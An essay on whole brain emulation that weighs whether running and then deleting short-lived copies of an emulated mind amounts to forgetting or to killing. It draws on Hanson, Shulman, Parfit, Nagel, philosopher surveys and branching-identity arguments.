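# Short-Lived Copies of an Emulated Mind: The Ethics and Law of Running and Deleting Them

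## What short-lived copies of an emulated mind are and why anyone would run them

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technique for reproducing a particular person's brain in software, closely enough that the software, called an emulation, thinks and behaves as that person would. Nobody has yet made an emulation of a human being. It would be a mind that exists as data, so it could be copied, stored and erased like other data. An operator, whoever controls the computers, could save an emulation at one moment, start many copies from that saved state, give each copy a short task, keep the results and erase the copies. Some writers regard erasing the copies as no worse than forgetting an afternoon. Others call it killing on a very large scale. Still others think that the copies have short lives, which may be good enough to be worth starting.

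### Scan, model, run

*If Uploads Come First*, by the economist Robin Hanson (1994), gives a still useful description of how to emulate a brain. Researchers first learn how the brain's small units, such as cells and synapses, behave, well enough to predict how each unit changes in response to signals. They then take apart one real brain and record every unit, its state and its connections. Finally, they run the whole model on a computer. Hanson compared this to porting a program to a new machine, which a programmer can do without understanding the program, as long as they know the language it is written in. Researchers might therefore build an emulation well before anyone can explain how thought works.

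Known methods of mapping a brain at this level of detail destroy it. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure: technicians fix the dead tissue chemically, cut it into sections often only tens of nanometres thick, image each section with an electron microscope and use software to trace the neurons from one section to the next. Because a biological person would not survive this, the original, meaning the person an operator copies, would probably be an emulation too.

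An emulation has to reproduce a brain's outputs through the same internal causes, while a simulation only has to match the outputs. Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, the model will most likely invent one, whereas an emulation would either find the memory or report that it had none.

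This distinction was at issue in a dispute over a fruit fly in March 2026. Eon Systems, a San Francisco startup, connected an existing model of the fly's brain to a virtual body, which walked to food, groomed itself and ate. The company's chief executive declared that they had uploaded a fly. Eon also aims to upload people, and its *Announcement* (2026) says a good upload "should feel like you". Its technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is more modest. Learning and hormonal change are largely missing from the model, and the team chose the links between brain and body partly by hand. The brain model selects a behaviour, and separately trained controllers move the legs. Lifelike movement is poor evidence that anyone has copied a particular animal. The critique *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* argues that a few rules in place of the brain, such as grooming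 when there is dust, would have produced much the same video. Bing Wen Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, made a similar point by experiment. Brunton's team trained a network built on a worm's wiring to drive a virtual fly's body, according to The Transmitter's *Digital sphinx raises questions about connectome models*.

The largest brain map so far covers the brain and nerve cord of a male fruit fly. Januszewski and Jain (2026), in *A connectomics milestone*, report that it holds more than 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections. Making it took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour, according to MRC LMB's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*. A human brain has 86 billion neurons, and researchers have mapped only about one cubic millimetre of one at the level of synapses. Recording living brains is even harder. No team has captured more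 than 90 percent of any animal's neurons at once, and the best recordings of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons, reach roughly half. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) therefore identifies experimental data as the main barrier, ahead of hardware and algorithms. Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* estimates that full emulations of the fly and the larval zebrafish are three to eight years away, and that a human emulation is a few decades away. Eon has a faster schedule and plans to emulate a mouse within two years, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Max Schons guesses that the first human emulation will arrive in the late 2040s, give or take 20 to 50 years, and cost tens of billions of dollars. Even that would be a generic human brain, pieced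 together from data on many individuals. An emulation with one person's memories and skills, the kind an employer would want to copy, would require further advances.

### From saved state to deletion

An operator would first store a complete record of the emulation at one moment. The record does not run, and nothing happens to anyone in it. In *The Age of Em*, a book forecasting an economy staffed by emulations, Hanson (2016) estimates that they could afford to store a copy of themselves at least every five minutes of subjective time. The operator would then have many saved moments to choose from.

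Next, the operator loads the chosen state into as many computers as the work requires. Every copy starts with the same memories, then has its own experiences. The copies diverge more over time, but after an hour they would differ by little more than one piece of work and each copy's thoughts while doing it.

Schons estimates that a human-scale model with the simplest possible neurons would need about 20,000 of today's graphics processors, so running a thousand copies at once would take 20 million. An operator could instead run the copies one after another on the same 20,000. A copy running at a thousand times human speed, which Hanson takes to be typical of his imagined economy, would get through a subjective hour (an hour as the copy experiences it) in 3.6 seconds.

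Each copy must also learn what its job is. The operator can brief the copies one by one after starting them, or brief the original before saving its state, so that every copy starts out knowing the background. The copy then does the work and hands over the result, which might be a contract clause or just a yes or no. Everything else from that hour, including dead ends and any change of mind, exists only in the copy's own state.

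The operator then deletes the copy by stopping it and erasing its state, so that nobody can resume it. The saved state it started from remains on file. The original may have been running the whole time, but it has none of the copy's memories from that hour.

Instead of deleting a copy at the end of its hour, an operator could archive it, which stops the copy but stores its final state so that someone could start it again the next day or a century later. Schons puts the working memory of a simple human-scale model at one to three petabytes, so a thousand complete archives would take up an exabyte or more. But copies that differ by only one hour would share most of their data, and an operator might store just the differences. Hanson adds another option, retirement, in which the copy keeps running very slowly and therefore very cheaply.

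Rollback returns a running emulation to an earlier saved state and erases what has happened since. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Carl Shulman, 2010), a paper for what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, suggests using it for treaty inspectors. A country could let emulated inspectors look at everything if they were regularly returned to a state from before the visit, so that they didn't remember the country's secrets. On the machine, rollback is hard to distinguish from deleting a copy and starting another from the same file, because both erase a period of experience and run the same saved state again. But after a rollback one emulation carries on from the earlier point, whereas when copies are deleted and restarted, the original may have lived through that period elsewhere and kept its own memories of it.

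A copy's memories do not necessarily return to the original. To copy a mind, a computer only has to read its whole state and write it somewhere else, but merging would require knowing how to fit the memories of two diverged brains into one. Hanson in 1994 placed this ability at a later stage, when people understand the brain's larger organisation well enough to alter it. Until then, a copy can still tell the original what it learned by ordinary means, such as a written note.

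### The economic case

Shulman starts from the fact that people work unevenly. They tire, they get bored with repetitive tasks, distractions linger, and they produce nothing while asleep. An operator who regularly saved an emulated worker's state could pick the save from when it worked best. For each short task, the operator would start a copy from that save and delete it when the task was done, freeing the computer to run another equally fresh copy for the next task. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold for tasks that take less than about an hour.

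Longer jobs need an extra step. An emulated contract lawyer, for example, may have to read a thick file before drafting an agreement. The operator lets the lawyer read the file, saves a new state right afterward, and starts a copy from that state for each part of the agreement. Every copy then remembers the file, so the lawyer only has to read it once.

The "severalfold" figure is a forecast based on assumptions. Shulman cites research on sleep loss, long shifts and rest breaks, which supports the premise that human performance varies a good deal. But nobody has measured the gain from restarting a worker at his best moment. The estimate also assumes that the copies do not object. Shulman is writing about what he calls superorganisms, groups of related emulations whose members will sacrifice themselves for shared aims, and he grants that emulations concerned for themselves would rather escape.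 An operator with unwilling copies would have to pay to guard them, which would use up some of the gain.

Hanson reaches a similar conclusion, though his estimate is smaller. He calls a copy made at the start of a workday and ended or retired by its close a "spur", and estimates that spurs cut costs by a factor of two or three. A rough calculation gives the same order of magnitude. Hanson's emulated workers work perhaps twelve hours of each subjective day, so one that runs around the clock at a constant speed uses two hours of computing for each hour of work. A spur that exists only to work uses one. Days off would increase the ratio.

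Hanson counts the loss of learning as the main drawback to this saving. A lawyer who has a hundred spurs draft one contract each doesn't gain the experience she would have gained by drafting them all herself. At the middle of his range, a continuing worker uses 2.5 units of computing per hour worked and a spur uses 1. The spur is then the better choice if the computing needed to brief it, plus the value of the lost learning, comes to less than 1.5 units per hour worked. Routine work would easily meet this condition, but an apprentice's work often would not. Hanson still expects spurs to do most of the work in such an economy, many of them on tasks lasting about a subjective hour. He expects the workers to be comfortable with this because they do not regard such an ending as death.

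His figures also rest on assumptions, which he states openly: emulations are cheap, markets are competitive and regulation is light. Under those conditions the practice would be hard to resist. Hanson estimates that almost all wages would fall to within roughly a factor of four of the cost of the hardware, because emulated workers are so easy to copy. Shulman argues that on such margins, even a modest advantage would let a line of copies that accepts deletion outbid its rivals for computers. A country could forbid the practice, but might then fall behind countries that did not. Few people would have to be willing, since, as Hanson pointed out in 1994, copies of a few capable people who accepted low wages could fill the market. The weakest assumption is light regulation. If governments agreed on a common rule and could enforce it, the pressure would ease, and both writers accept that such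 coordination is possible in principle.

Some reasons for running short-lived copies have little to do with saving on wages. A spur can audit private accounts, report only whether it found a crime, and then be deleted along with everything else it saw. Shulman suggests that an operator could teach thousands of copies in different ways, make the next round of copies from the one that learned best, and delete the rest. He also thinks short-lived copies could be easier to trust, because an operator can exhaustively test the loyalties of one saved state, and copies run briefly from that state have no time for those loyalties to change.

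That last use may remain a reason to run copies even if the argument from cheap labour fails, since that argument requires human work to be worth buying. Hanson assumes that when emulations arrive, other artificial intelligence will be less than halfway to human ability. This now looks unlikely, because human emulation is perhaps decades away and AI is moving much faster than he allowed for. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* examines the hope that emulations could supply more human thinking of a kind people trust while far more capable AI systems arrive. An operator with that aim might run short-lived copies even if they cost more than a machine that does the same job.

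### A thousand copies for an hour

In the standing example, an operator starts 1,000 copies from one saved state. Each copy works for one subjective hour on a different task. The operator keeps the outputs and deletes every copy. Together the copies do 1,000 hours of work, about half a year at forty hours a week, and no one remembers any of it. The original is unchanged, and the saved state can be run again.

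Whether it is wrong to run and delete these copies depends on whether they have moral status, that is, whether they count morally for their own sake, and if they do, on what an hour of life followed by deletion does to them. The economic case for running them has no bearing on this because, as Shulman observes, emulations could replace human workers whether or not they have mental states. Hanson expected people to disagree about whether an emulation feels anything, and many to believe that it does, since it must act exactly as if it did.

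The practice also raises the question of whether the statute, contract or licence governing such a mind permits it. Answering the moral question would not settle this, since the law or a licence can permit something wrong or forbid something harmless. In 2015 the writer DataPacRat asked whether such copying would fall within a fictional licence for an uploaded mind, and left the question unanswered.

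## The view that deletion is only forgetting

Someone who drinks too much at a party may remember none of it the next day, but nobody thinks that a person has died. In 1994 Hanson predicted that some emulated people would see the end of a copy the same way. If a copy failed at its work, ran out of money and lost its computer, many people would dread that as death, he wrote, but others would feel that they had lost only their experiences since the last copying. In his later book, the second attitude is normal among emulated workers, who see a copy that ends after a short task as "a part of them they choose not to remember". Shulman suggests that someone might see deleting an emulation and replacing it with a copy made the night before as no worse than forgetting a night out.

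Both writers were forecasting what emulated people would believe. Hanson expected the attitude to spread by selection, whether or not it is correct, because emulations untroubled by such endings would take profitable gambles that others refuse and end up with more copies. If a thousand emulated workers were calm about deletion, the most likely explanation would be that operators had picked calm ones. The workers might also be calm for reasons other than believing that deletion is only forgetting. Shulman points out that someone who regards deletion as death could still accept it, like a soldier willing to die for her country, as long as other copies took up her projects. Hanson, replying in *Shulman On Superorgs*, thought that acceptance would require much less devotion, since an emulation could agree before copying to the terms on which the copy's life would end.

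For an argument that deletion really is like forgetting, one has to go to the philosopher Derek Parfit, whom Shulman cites.

### Relation R

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) argued that people concerned about their own future have reason to care about a relation between a mind at one time and a mind at another. He called this Relation R and defined it as psychological connectedness, psychological continuity or both, with any cause. Most people would say instead that they want to still be there, which Parfit thought was a mistake.

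Connectedness consists of direct links, as when a woman remembers yesterday's lunch, carries out an intention she formed last week, or still has the beliefs and desires she had last month. One day may have several thousand such links to the next, or only one. Parfit calls connectedness strong when the links over a day number at least half of those that hold over every day in the lives of nearly all actual people. Continuity consists of overlapping chains of strong connectedness. At sixty the woman may remember little of being twenty, but she is continuous with her younger self because each day in between was strongly connected to the day before.

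Parfit needed the chains because identity is transitive. If A is the same person as B, and B is the same person as C, then A is the same person as C. Strong connectedness isn't transitive, because the links fade with time. Continuity is, so it can serve as a test of identity, provided that nobody else is continuous with the same past. Copying breaks that condition. An operator who starts a thousand copies produces a thousand minds with an equal claim to be the earlier person, and they cannot all be one person. But Relation R can hold between one earlier mind and any number of later ones.

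The words "with any cause" matter for emulations. Parfit's standard example is a machine that scans a traveller's body on Earth, destroys it, and builds an exact replica on Mars out of new matter. He thinks this is about as good as ordinary survival. He compares wanting to keep the same brain to wanting to keep one's own wedding ring rather than an exact duplicate, a wish he considers not irrational but not very important. Thomas Nagel disagreed, holding that a person essentially is a particular brain. Anyone who shares Nagel's view will reject Parfit's argument, but would then have to explain what takes the place of the brain for a mind that runs on whatever processors are free.

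### The dying traveller and the sleeping pill

In Parfit's next version of the story, a new scanner no longer destroys the traveller's body, but it damages his heart, and he learns that he will die within a few days. He talks over an intercom to his replica on Mars, who promises to look after his wife and children and finish his book. Parfit calls this the branch-line case because the traveller's life is a short side branch, while the main line continues on Mars for another forty years.

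Parfit claims that the traveller's relation to the replica contains almost everything that matters in survival, though most people would say that the traveller is about to die and that the replica is a small consolation. He defends this claim by comparing the traveller to someone who has taken a sleeping pill of a kind he had used himself. Some sleeping pills cause amnesia for the period before sleep. A person who takes one may stay awake for an hour and the next morning remember nothing of the second half of it. During that half-hour the person is also on a branch line, which ends when he falls asleep. If he solves a problem that has been worrying him, he has to write himself a letter about it. Parfit once found such a letter under his razor. Yet people who take the pill do not fear falling asleep.

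Parfit acknowledges that the traveller and his replica are alive at the same time, while the pill case has no such overlap. He therefore adds an imaginary case in which he can split his mind in two by raising an eyebrow. In an exam he splits it for ten minutes, works on a different calculation with each hand, and then reunites it. Afterwards he remembers doing both calculations, and remembers being unaware, in each stream, of what he was thinking in the other. He finds it hard to believe that two extra people lived for ten minutes and then vanished. If one mind can have two streams for a while, an overlap between two lives need not be alarming.

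### From the pill to the one-hour copy

Applied to the standing example, in which a copy works for an hour and the original lives on, the argument has these steps:

1. What people have reason to care about in their own future is Relation R, whatever its cause, and this can hold without identity.
2. A person who has taken the pill loses very little by falling asleep, although nobody will remember the last half-hour.
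3. The loss is small because the person who wakes is continuous with the one who took the pill, and has nearly all the same memories, plans and character.
4. When the hour ends, the original is likewise continuous with the mind from which the copy started.
5. The copy's situation differs in lasting an hour instead of half an hour, and in that the original has been running meanwhile. These differences matter little.
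6. So deletion costs the copy about as much as falling asleep costs the person who took the pill.

The conclusion applies to each of the thousand copies separately. None has been apart from the original for more than an hour, so none loses more than an hour. The practice as a whole may still involve a loss, because, as Parfit says, most people whose lives have been worth living value being able to remember them, and here a thousand hours go unremembered. That would be a serious loss if the hours had been spent on holiday, but many people would be glad to forget a thousand hours of checking invoices.

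The argument also assumes that somebody goes on living. If the original has died and nobody runs the saved state again, all that remains is a file that an operator could use to make such a person.

### Who wakes up?

The obvious objection is that the person who takes the pill wakes up, and the copy does not. Somebody who accepts the first step can reply that "wakes up" means only that a mind continuous with the one before the pill is awake the next morning, and that the original stands in the same relation to the copy. If the critic answers that the sleeper keeps the same brain, the dispute returns to the wedding ring example.

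This reply makes the copy's prospects look better partly by making everyone else's look worse. Parfit (1987) acknowledged in *A Response* that if having a replica is as good as ordinary survival, then ordinary survival is no better than being destroyed and replicated. On his view, the special tie that people imagine between themselves today and themselves tomorrow was never there. He reported that when he managed to convince himself of this, it stunned his direct concern for his own future for a while, but the old belief came back when he forgot the arguments.

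Karnofsky, in *What counts as death?*, holds that he stops existing at every moment and that a new person replaces him. He cares about his future selves much as he cares about friends, because they share his personality and will carry on his projects and relationships. Copies of him would be him in one sense and not in another, just as his future selves are. On this view, deleting a one-hour copy does little harm, since the original can carry on the projects. But Karnofsky adds that someone could agree with him about identity and still care a great deal, for its own sake, whether their future selves get to exist. A deleted copy of such a person would lose all the future selves it would have had, however long the original lived. The argument therefore needs a view about what makes an ending bad as well as Relation R, and opponents who call deletion killing hold a different view.

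### Descendants and siblings

The comparison with a night out oversimplifies the relation between the copy and the original. Shulman distinguishes an emulation's descendants, which come from it, from its "copy-siblings", which come from the same ancestor. If the operator saves the original at nine o'clock, starts a copy at once and deletes the copy at ten, the original at ten is a descendant of the mind that existed at nine but a sibling of the copy.

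Strictly, then, Relation R in its forward-looking form does not run from the copy at ten to the original at five past ten. Parfit recognises this in his own cases, saying that after taking the pill he is continuous with himself in the past but not with himself in the future. He calls it "slightly inconvenient" that the replica is continuous with the traveller as he was that morning and not as he is now. The original will carry on whatever the copy had at nine, such as its marriage, its unfinished book and its plan to visit Venice. If the copy decides at half past nine to make peace with its brother, the original won't know unless the copy leaves a note.

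To take comfort in the original's future, the copy has to extend its concern back to the copying at nine o'clock and then forward through the original's life. Parfit describes the same reasoning for the dying traveller and admits that it is difficult, calling this "one of the cases where my view is hardest to believe". Before pressing the button, the traveller could look forward to forty years on Mars, but after pressing it and talking to the replica, he could not look forward to them in the same way. Parfit thinks this difficulty is to be expected and so is no argument against his view. He may be right, but the view is still more persuasive to the original at five to nine, who has nothing to lose, than to the copy at five to ten.

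The exam doesn't help as much as Parfit supposes. It is hard to believe that it involves two people with ten-minute lives mainly because the streams rejoin and one person remembers both. The copies never rejoin anyone. Deleting a copy combines the permanent loss in the pill case with the overlap in the exam, where each occurs without the other. Parfit treats two features that are harmless separately as harmless together, and a critic can reply that overlap matters exactly when only one of the two parties will continue.

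A good answer to this critic is to remove the overlap. Suppose the operator pauses the original at nine, runs the copy until ten, deletes it, and only then lets the original continue. The sequence is now the same as with the pill, an hour of experience followed by a mind that carries on from before that hour. Parfit notes that the pill would match his own story exactly if the replica came into existence only after the traveller's death. The copy still does the same work, has the same thoughts and stops at the same moment as it would without the pause. A critic who accepts the pill and the paused version but condemns the ordinary one has to say that the copy's fate depends on whether the original was running on another computer at the same time. The critic can avoid this by condemning the paused version too, but then has to explain why the pill is harmless. The survival of the sleeper's brain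 explains this only for someone who thinks that the particular brain matters.

Shulman offers a separate reason for siblings to care about one another. If an emulation makes two copies and cares equally about both, its wishes will usually be best served if each copy cares about the other as much as about itself, so it would want to encourage that attitude in them. This explains why an original might train itself to see its siblings' futures as its own, but it gives the copy no evidence that they are.

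If a copy runs for only an hour, "I shall forget this" is still a fair description of what happens to the contents of its mind when it is deleted. Anyone who thinks deletion is much worse than taking a pill that erases an hour of memory has to explain the harm by something other than lost memories and plans, such as the ending of a subject with a life of its own.

### What philosophers told the surveys

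Shulman cited the first PhilPapers survey as a sign that many people might accept a broad view of survival. Bourget and Chalmers (2014) reported the results of the survey, in which professional philosophers were asked 30 questions in late 2009, in *What do philosophers believe?* One question was whether a person survives or dies when a teletransporter destroys their body and builds a replica from new matter. According to Shulman, more than a third of the philosophers accepted or leaned towards survival, and slightly fewer accepted or leaned towards death.

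The organisers repeated the survey in 2020 with a much wider group, inviting 7,685 philosophers, of whom 1,785 completed it. They also added a question about mind uploading, in which a digital emulation replaces a person's brain. About 1,000 people answered the uploading question, and nearly 1,600 answered the one about the teletransporter.

| 2020 question | Survival | Death | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
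| Teletransporter, new matter | 35.2% | 40.1% | 24.8% |
| Mind uploading | 27.5% | 54.2% | 18.4% |

Much of the apparent reversal in the teletransporter result since 2009 may come from surveying a wider group and changing how skipped answers were counted. When the organisers compared similar departments in the two years, the teletransporter question was not among the ten with the largest shifts in opinion, the smallest of which was 3.1 points.

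The majority for "death" on uploading is weaker evidence against Parfit's side than it seems. In the same survey, 43.7 percent favoured a psychological account of personal identity, far more than thought that a person survives uploading. So some respondents probably doubted that a digital emulation would have the right kind of mind, or any mind. Those doubts are about moving from a brain to a computer, whereas a short-lived copy starts from a mind that is already on one.

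Both questions also concern a descendant, as Shulman noted about the first survey. In each case, the old body is gone and one successor remains. A philosopher who answers "survival" may well think that a replica is somebody else when the original still exists alongside it. The organisers also didn't ask whether the outcome would be bad. Parfit's central claim is that a person can fail to survive and still have nearly everything that matters in survival, so a philosopher who agreed with him completely could answer "death". The surveys show that experts disagree about identity across copying, but nobody has asked them, on this scale, whether deleting a copy after an hour or after a year is a loss.

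### An hour, a month, ten years

Parfit thinks that a dying person's relation to a replica is about as good as ordinary survival if the two lives diverged ten minutes ago. If they diverged forty years ago, he thinks it is better than ordinary death but not nearly as good as survival. A copy that has run for an hour is plainly close to the ten-minute case. It has done one piece of work, and a note can pass on most of what it learned.

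The forgetting view is harder to defend when the copy runs for a month. A copy of a lawyer might spend that month negotiating a difficult contract. At sixteen waking hours a day, she has about 480 hours that the original does not share. She may have changed her mind about her profession, or she and someone on the other side of the negotiation may have fallen in love. Parfit's own remarks on love are awkward for the forgetting view here. He argues that a man who loves a woman called Mary Smith should go on to love her replica, because the replica remembers their months or years together. By the same reasoning, the person who fell in love with the copy loses her when she is deleted, because the original remembers nothing of the month and would be a stranger.

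After the copy and the original have lived apart for ten years, about twenty years of change separate them, ten on each side. Parfit uses a twenty-year interval to show that strong connectedness runs out. He says he is the same person he was twenty years ago but is no longer strongly connected to that younger self. Deletion becomes too great a loss to call "only" forgetting well before it stops being comparable to forgetting. An illness that erased ten years of someone's memory, along with every friendship and skill acquired in that time, would be a catastrophe.

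The copy and the original gradually lose the memories and traits they share. If a mind loses half of its memories and traits every ten years, at a steady rate, and the copy and the original lose theirs independently, then the share of the starting mind that both still have after *t* years is (1/2)^(2*t*/10).

| Length of run | Waking hours the original does not share | Share of the starting mind both still have |
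|---|---|---|
| One hour | 1 | 99.998% |
| One month | about 480 | 98.9% |
| Ten years | about 58,000 | 25% |

The ten-year half-life is invented, and nobody knows the true figure or whether one number could capture it. But any steady rate of change gives a smooth curve with no step. Using Parfit's "at least half" to set a copy's legal age would be arbitrary. On these assumptions the two minds would reach that level after five years, but Parfit introduced it to say when one day is closely enough linked to the next to form part of a chain, and he said that nobody could plausibly define the right amount with precision.

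What a copy loses by deletion also depends on what changed during its run, not only on how long it ran. The month in the table reduces the shared mind by only about one percent, yet it is the month in which the lawyer fell in love. In discussing partial survival, Parfit says that the value of a relation to some later person depends on how closely connected the two are and on what one thinks of that person's qualities. He would gladly lose his laziness and his fear of flying, although each loss would make him less connected to his present self. By the same reasoning, a copy may have a lot to lose after a short run. If a copy gives up smoking or recovers from a long grief during its month, its deletion leaves an original who still smokes or still grieves.

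On this view, the case for deletion therefore weakens the longer a copy runs. It is good after an hour of routine work and doubtful after some weeks, and after ten years there are strong reasons against deletion. An operator who accepts the view has to choose a cut-off by convention. Hanson's spurs, which last a working day at most, would fall within almost any cut-off. For longer runs, archiving becomes more attractive as the copy diverges, because it keeps what the original never had, such as the month of negotiations, the new friend and the changed mind.

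## The view that each deletion kills a person

Suppose a copy of a lawyer has been running since nine o'clock and will be deleted at ten. At five to ten she is tired of the clause she is drafting and has decided to ring her brother. She knows she is about to be deleted and is afraid. The original is in a meeting on another computer and feels none of this. When the operator deletes the copy, her thoughts stop, and the original does not continue them. People who call this killing think the loss of that hour is a smaller harm than the loss of the future she would have had.

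Someone who calls the deletion killing must believe that the copy is a person and that nobody alive after ten is her. Memory is a weaker basis for the second belief than cause and effect, because the original shares nearly all of the copy's memories. The person who wakes after taking Parfit's sleeping pill has a mind that developed out of the one that fell asleep. The original's mind did not develop out of the copy's, and it would be the same at ten if the copy had never run, whether or not the operator paused the original for the hour. A person who reasons this way can accept the pill and condemn the deletion without caring which hardware a mind runs on.

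A difficulty for this view is that rollback also becomes killing. Shulman's treaty inspector would die after every visit, although someone with her name and all her memories up to that morning would go home to her family. Parfit could also ask why descent from a mind's last state should matter so much more than descent from its state an hour earlier. The only answer may be that the copy's own experience either goes on or stops.

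### One ends while the others run

*Ethics of brain emulations*, by the Oxford researcher Anders Sandberg (2014), is an early overview of these problems. According to Cision's *Can software suffer?*, a press release about the paper, one of its open questions was what happens if somebody "kills" one version of an emulation and leaves others running. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg explains that this is confusing because death may involve suffering and always stops experience and identity irreversibly, but an emulation can have "partial deaths". It might risk its life, be destroyed, and be restored from a backup without its most recent memories, which does not seem as bad.

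The one-hour copy fits only part of that description. The lawyer's character and nearly all her memories continue in the original, so in one sense her identity continues too. But nobody restores the copy, and the experience she was having at 9:55 has stopped for good. Her deletion is a partial death if one thinks of the lawyer as a single person running in two places, but it is hard to see how it is partial for the copy herself.

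*The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) takes a milder view than either. If other copies exist, someone can restore a deleted one from backup, so deleting it seems at worst like damaging property. This comparison ignores the possibility that deletion wrongs the copy itself. As *Moral Status* explains, someone who destroys a working car for no reason may wrong its owner but does not wrong the car, whereas someone who harms a person wrongs that person. The comparison also requires a backup that could restore what the operator deleted. The nine o'clock saved state can't, because restarting it produces another lawyer at nine, who has made no decision about her brother.

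### Branching identity

*Nondestructive Mind Uploading and the Stream of Consciousness* defends the view that when someone makes an upload and leaves the original brain intact, the person's stream of consciousness branches into both. People often assume instead that the stream stays with the brain and the upload begins a new one. Michael Cerullo bases the argument for branching on split-brain patients, in whom surgeons have cut most of the connections between the two hemispheres to treat epilepsy. Cerullo takes tests on these patients to show two conscious selves after the operation. People who lose a whole hemisphere seem to remain themselves, whichever one they lose, and Cerullo reasons that if either hemisphere could carry on a person's consciousness alone, it can't fail to do so merely because the other is still there. Cerullo concludes that both selves continue the earlier one.

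A second argument uses imaginary machines that repeatedly take over from a brain's neurons and then return control, with each step lasting 30 milliseconds or less, too short for anyone to perceive. If consciousness could continue only in the brain, or only in the machines, one subject would repeatedly replace another in the middle of a single perception, and nothing in the person's behaviour would show it. Cerullo thinks this absurd and concludes that consciousness continues in both.

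If so, the copy at nine is as much the lawyer as the original is. Cerullo's advice about uploading suggests that this doesn't help the operator. After the copying, the two minds have different experiences and become different selves, and the one left in the biological body will still die. Cerullo therefore recommends destroying the brain during uploading to avoid creating a "terminal branch", which is what an operator deliberately creates by running a one-hour copy.

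On the branching view, the original also has reason to fear the deletion. If the lawyer's consciousness will continue in both the copy and the original, then at five to nine she can expect to be someone who stops at ten, as well as someone who doesn't. As *Worm-theoretic Persistence and Temporal Predication* explains, David Lewis held that people who are distinct after a split were already distinct before it, and had shared one life until then. On his account, deleting a forty-year-old's copy after an hour ends a life of forty years and an hour.

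*Branching Is Not a Bug; It's a Feature* rejects Lewis's account and relies on the distinction between a type and its tokens, such as a novel and its printed copies. If the lawyer is the type, she survives as long as one token does. But a printed copy has no experience to cut short, whereas an emulated one may, so a deleted token may lose something even if the type survives.

Cerullo's theory does not specify when a copy and its original become two people, so it is hard to apply to a copy that has had an hour of different experience. Its simplest definition covers only the instant of copying, when the second mind must have at least half of the first one's psychological structure. Cerullo leaves open whether uploads made a minute apart share an identity. The theory's evidence from split-brain patients is also disputable, because philosophers have never agreed on what the operation does to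 a person's identity.

### Emma

In *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, the philosophers Bradley and Saad (2025) argue from common-sense morality and leave the theory of identity largely open. They imagine a company in 2080 that builds an emulation called Emma and trains her to share human values. The company combines brain scans of thousands of volunteers rather than uploading any one person. It begins with averages of their settings and adjusts the result by trial and error. After several million years' worth of processing, Emma's mind works rather like that of someone dreaming or psychotic. After another million or so, she thinks coherently. The company then tests her, erases her memory and alters her when she makes choices it dislikes, and often rolls her back to fresher states. It also develops a way for her to divide a research problem among copies that exist just long enough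 to solve their parts and report.

Wrongful destruction is one of ten wrongs that Bradley and Saad find in this story. They accept that a person may survive some kinds of memory erasure, and even fission. But the company routinely deletes copies of Emma, leaving no remnant of the person. Destroying a person typically wrongs them seriously, unless there is an excuse such as self-defence. Bradley and Saad reject that excuse here because Emma poses no immediate threat and the company created any danger she might pose later. The best excuse they can find is that the company treats Emma's kind so badly that continuing to exist would be worse for them than being destroyed.

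Neither excuse helps the operator in the running example, who deletes the copies to free up computers and presumably says that they were treated well. The operator might instead appeal to the original's consent before the copying, or to the original's survival. Deletion in Emma's story leaves nothing of the person, whereas the lawyer's original is still there and remembers everything up to nine o'clock. Bradley and Saad make a strong case that the operator owes a justification, but they do not show that the original's survival could never provide one.

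They also argue that doubt about Emma's moral status is no excuse. They think it would be unreasonable, on current evidence, to put the probability that she has moral interests comparable to a human's below 1 percent, and that even 1 percent would be enough to require a justification. If an operator gives the same 1 percent probability to the claim that each deletion kills a person, the expected toll of the standing example is ten deaths, in exchange for about half a year of office work. The actual toll would be either zero or a thousand, since the claim is true of all the copies or of none.

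### What the copy loses

Painless deletion could be bad for a copy even though she never suffers from it. Nagel (1970), in *Death*, argued that death, if it is bad for human beings, is bad because of the good things it takes away, and that a person can suffer a loss without feeling it. A man whose friends betray him behind his back is unfortunate even if he never finds out. If a brain injury leaves an intelligent adult with the mental life of a contented infant, he does not mind his condition, but people pity him because of what he was and what he could have been.

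This is the deprivation account of death's badness. One can write it as a subtraction:

loss = value of the life the victim would otherwise have had − value of the life the victim had

A copy who would otherwise have had forty more good years loses them when deleted. The original may enjoy forty years of her own, but these don't benefit the copy if the copy is a different person. The forgetting view implies that deletion gets worse the longer a copy runs, whereas on the deprivation account a copy deleted after an hour loses at least as much as one deleted after ten years, if both would have lived to the same age. Bradley and Saad add that death might be much worse for an emulation than for a typical human, because the emulation might have lived indefinitely.

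The copy's forty years would not be as good as the original's, at least at first. The original already has the job, the house and the husband, and the copy may not be able to share any of them. If the operator released her at ten, she would be more like a refugee, with her skills and memories but nowhere to go. How much she loses by deletion therefore depends partly on what place other people would have made for her, though few would say that a refugee's death is a small loss to the refugee.

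If the operator gave up the plan to delete the copy, she would run for as long as somebody paid for the computers, and deleting her takes that time from her. The operator may object that she loses only a minute, because nobody would have started her except to get an hour's work, and if this deletion had failed, a second attempt would have followed within a minute. But an intention to kill someone can't make the killing harmless. If it could, a gunman with an accomplice round the corner would take only a minute from his victim, and a couple who had a child intending to kill it at five would deprive it of nothing when they did.

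The operator has a more serious defence, which is that it pays to keep the copy running. Ceasing to pay is more like withdrawing support than shooting someone, and a duty to run a thousand extra minds for ever would be heavy. But the operator created the copy's need for support, much as parents create a child's. An operator can also stop paying for processors without erasing anything, so the cost of running a mind is a much stronger reason to stop it than to make sure that nobody can start it again.

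Nagel thought the most serious difficulty for his account was deciding how possible a future must be for its loss to count as a misfortune. Blindness, for example, is no misfortune for a mole. Perhaps an hour is the natural lifespan of a one-hour copy, and she loses nothing when it ends. *Identity from the Outside* (2026), a paper on AI clones of people's personalities, describes a "delegate" that its maker restricts to one task and a limited lifespan. The delegate ends by issuing a final report called a testament. The paper warns that if such a clone can be made, "disposable individual" becomes a moral category as well as an engineering convenience.

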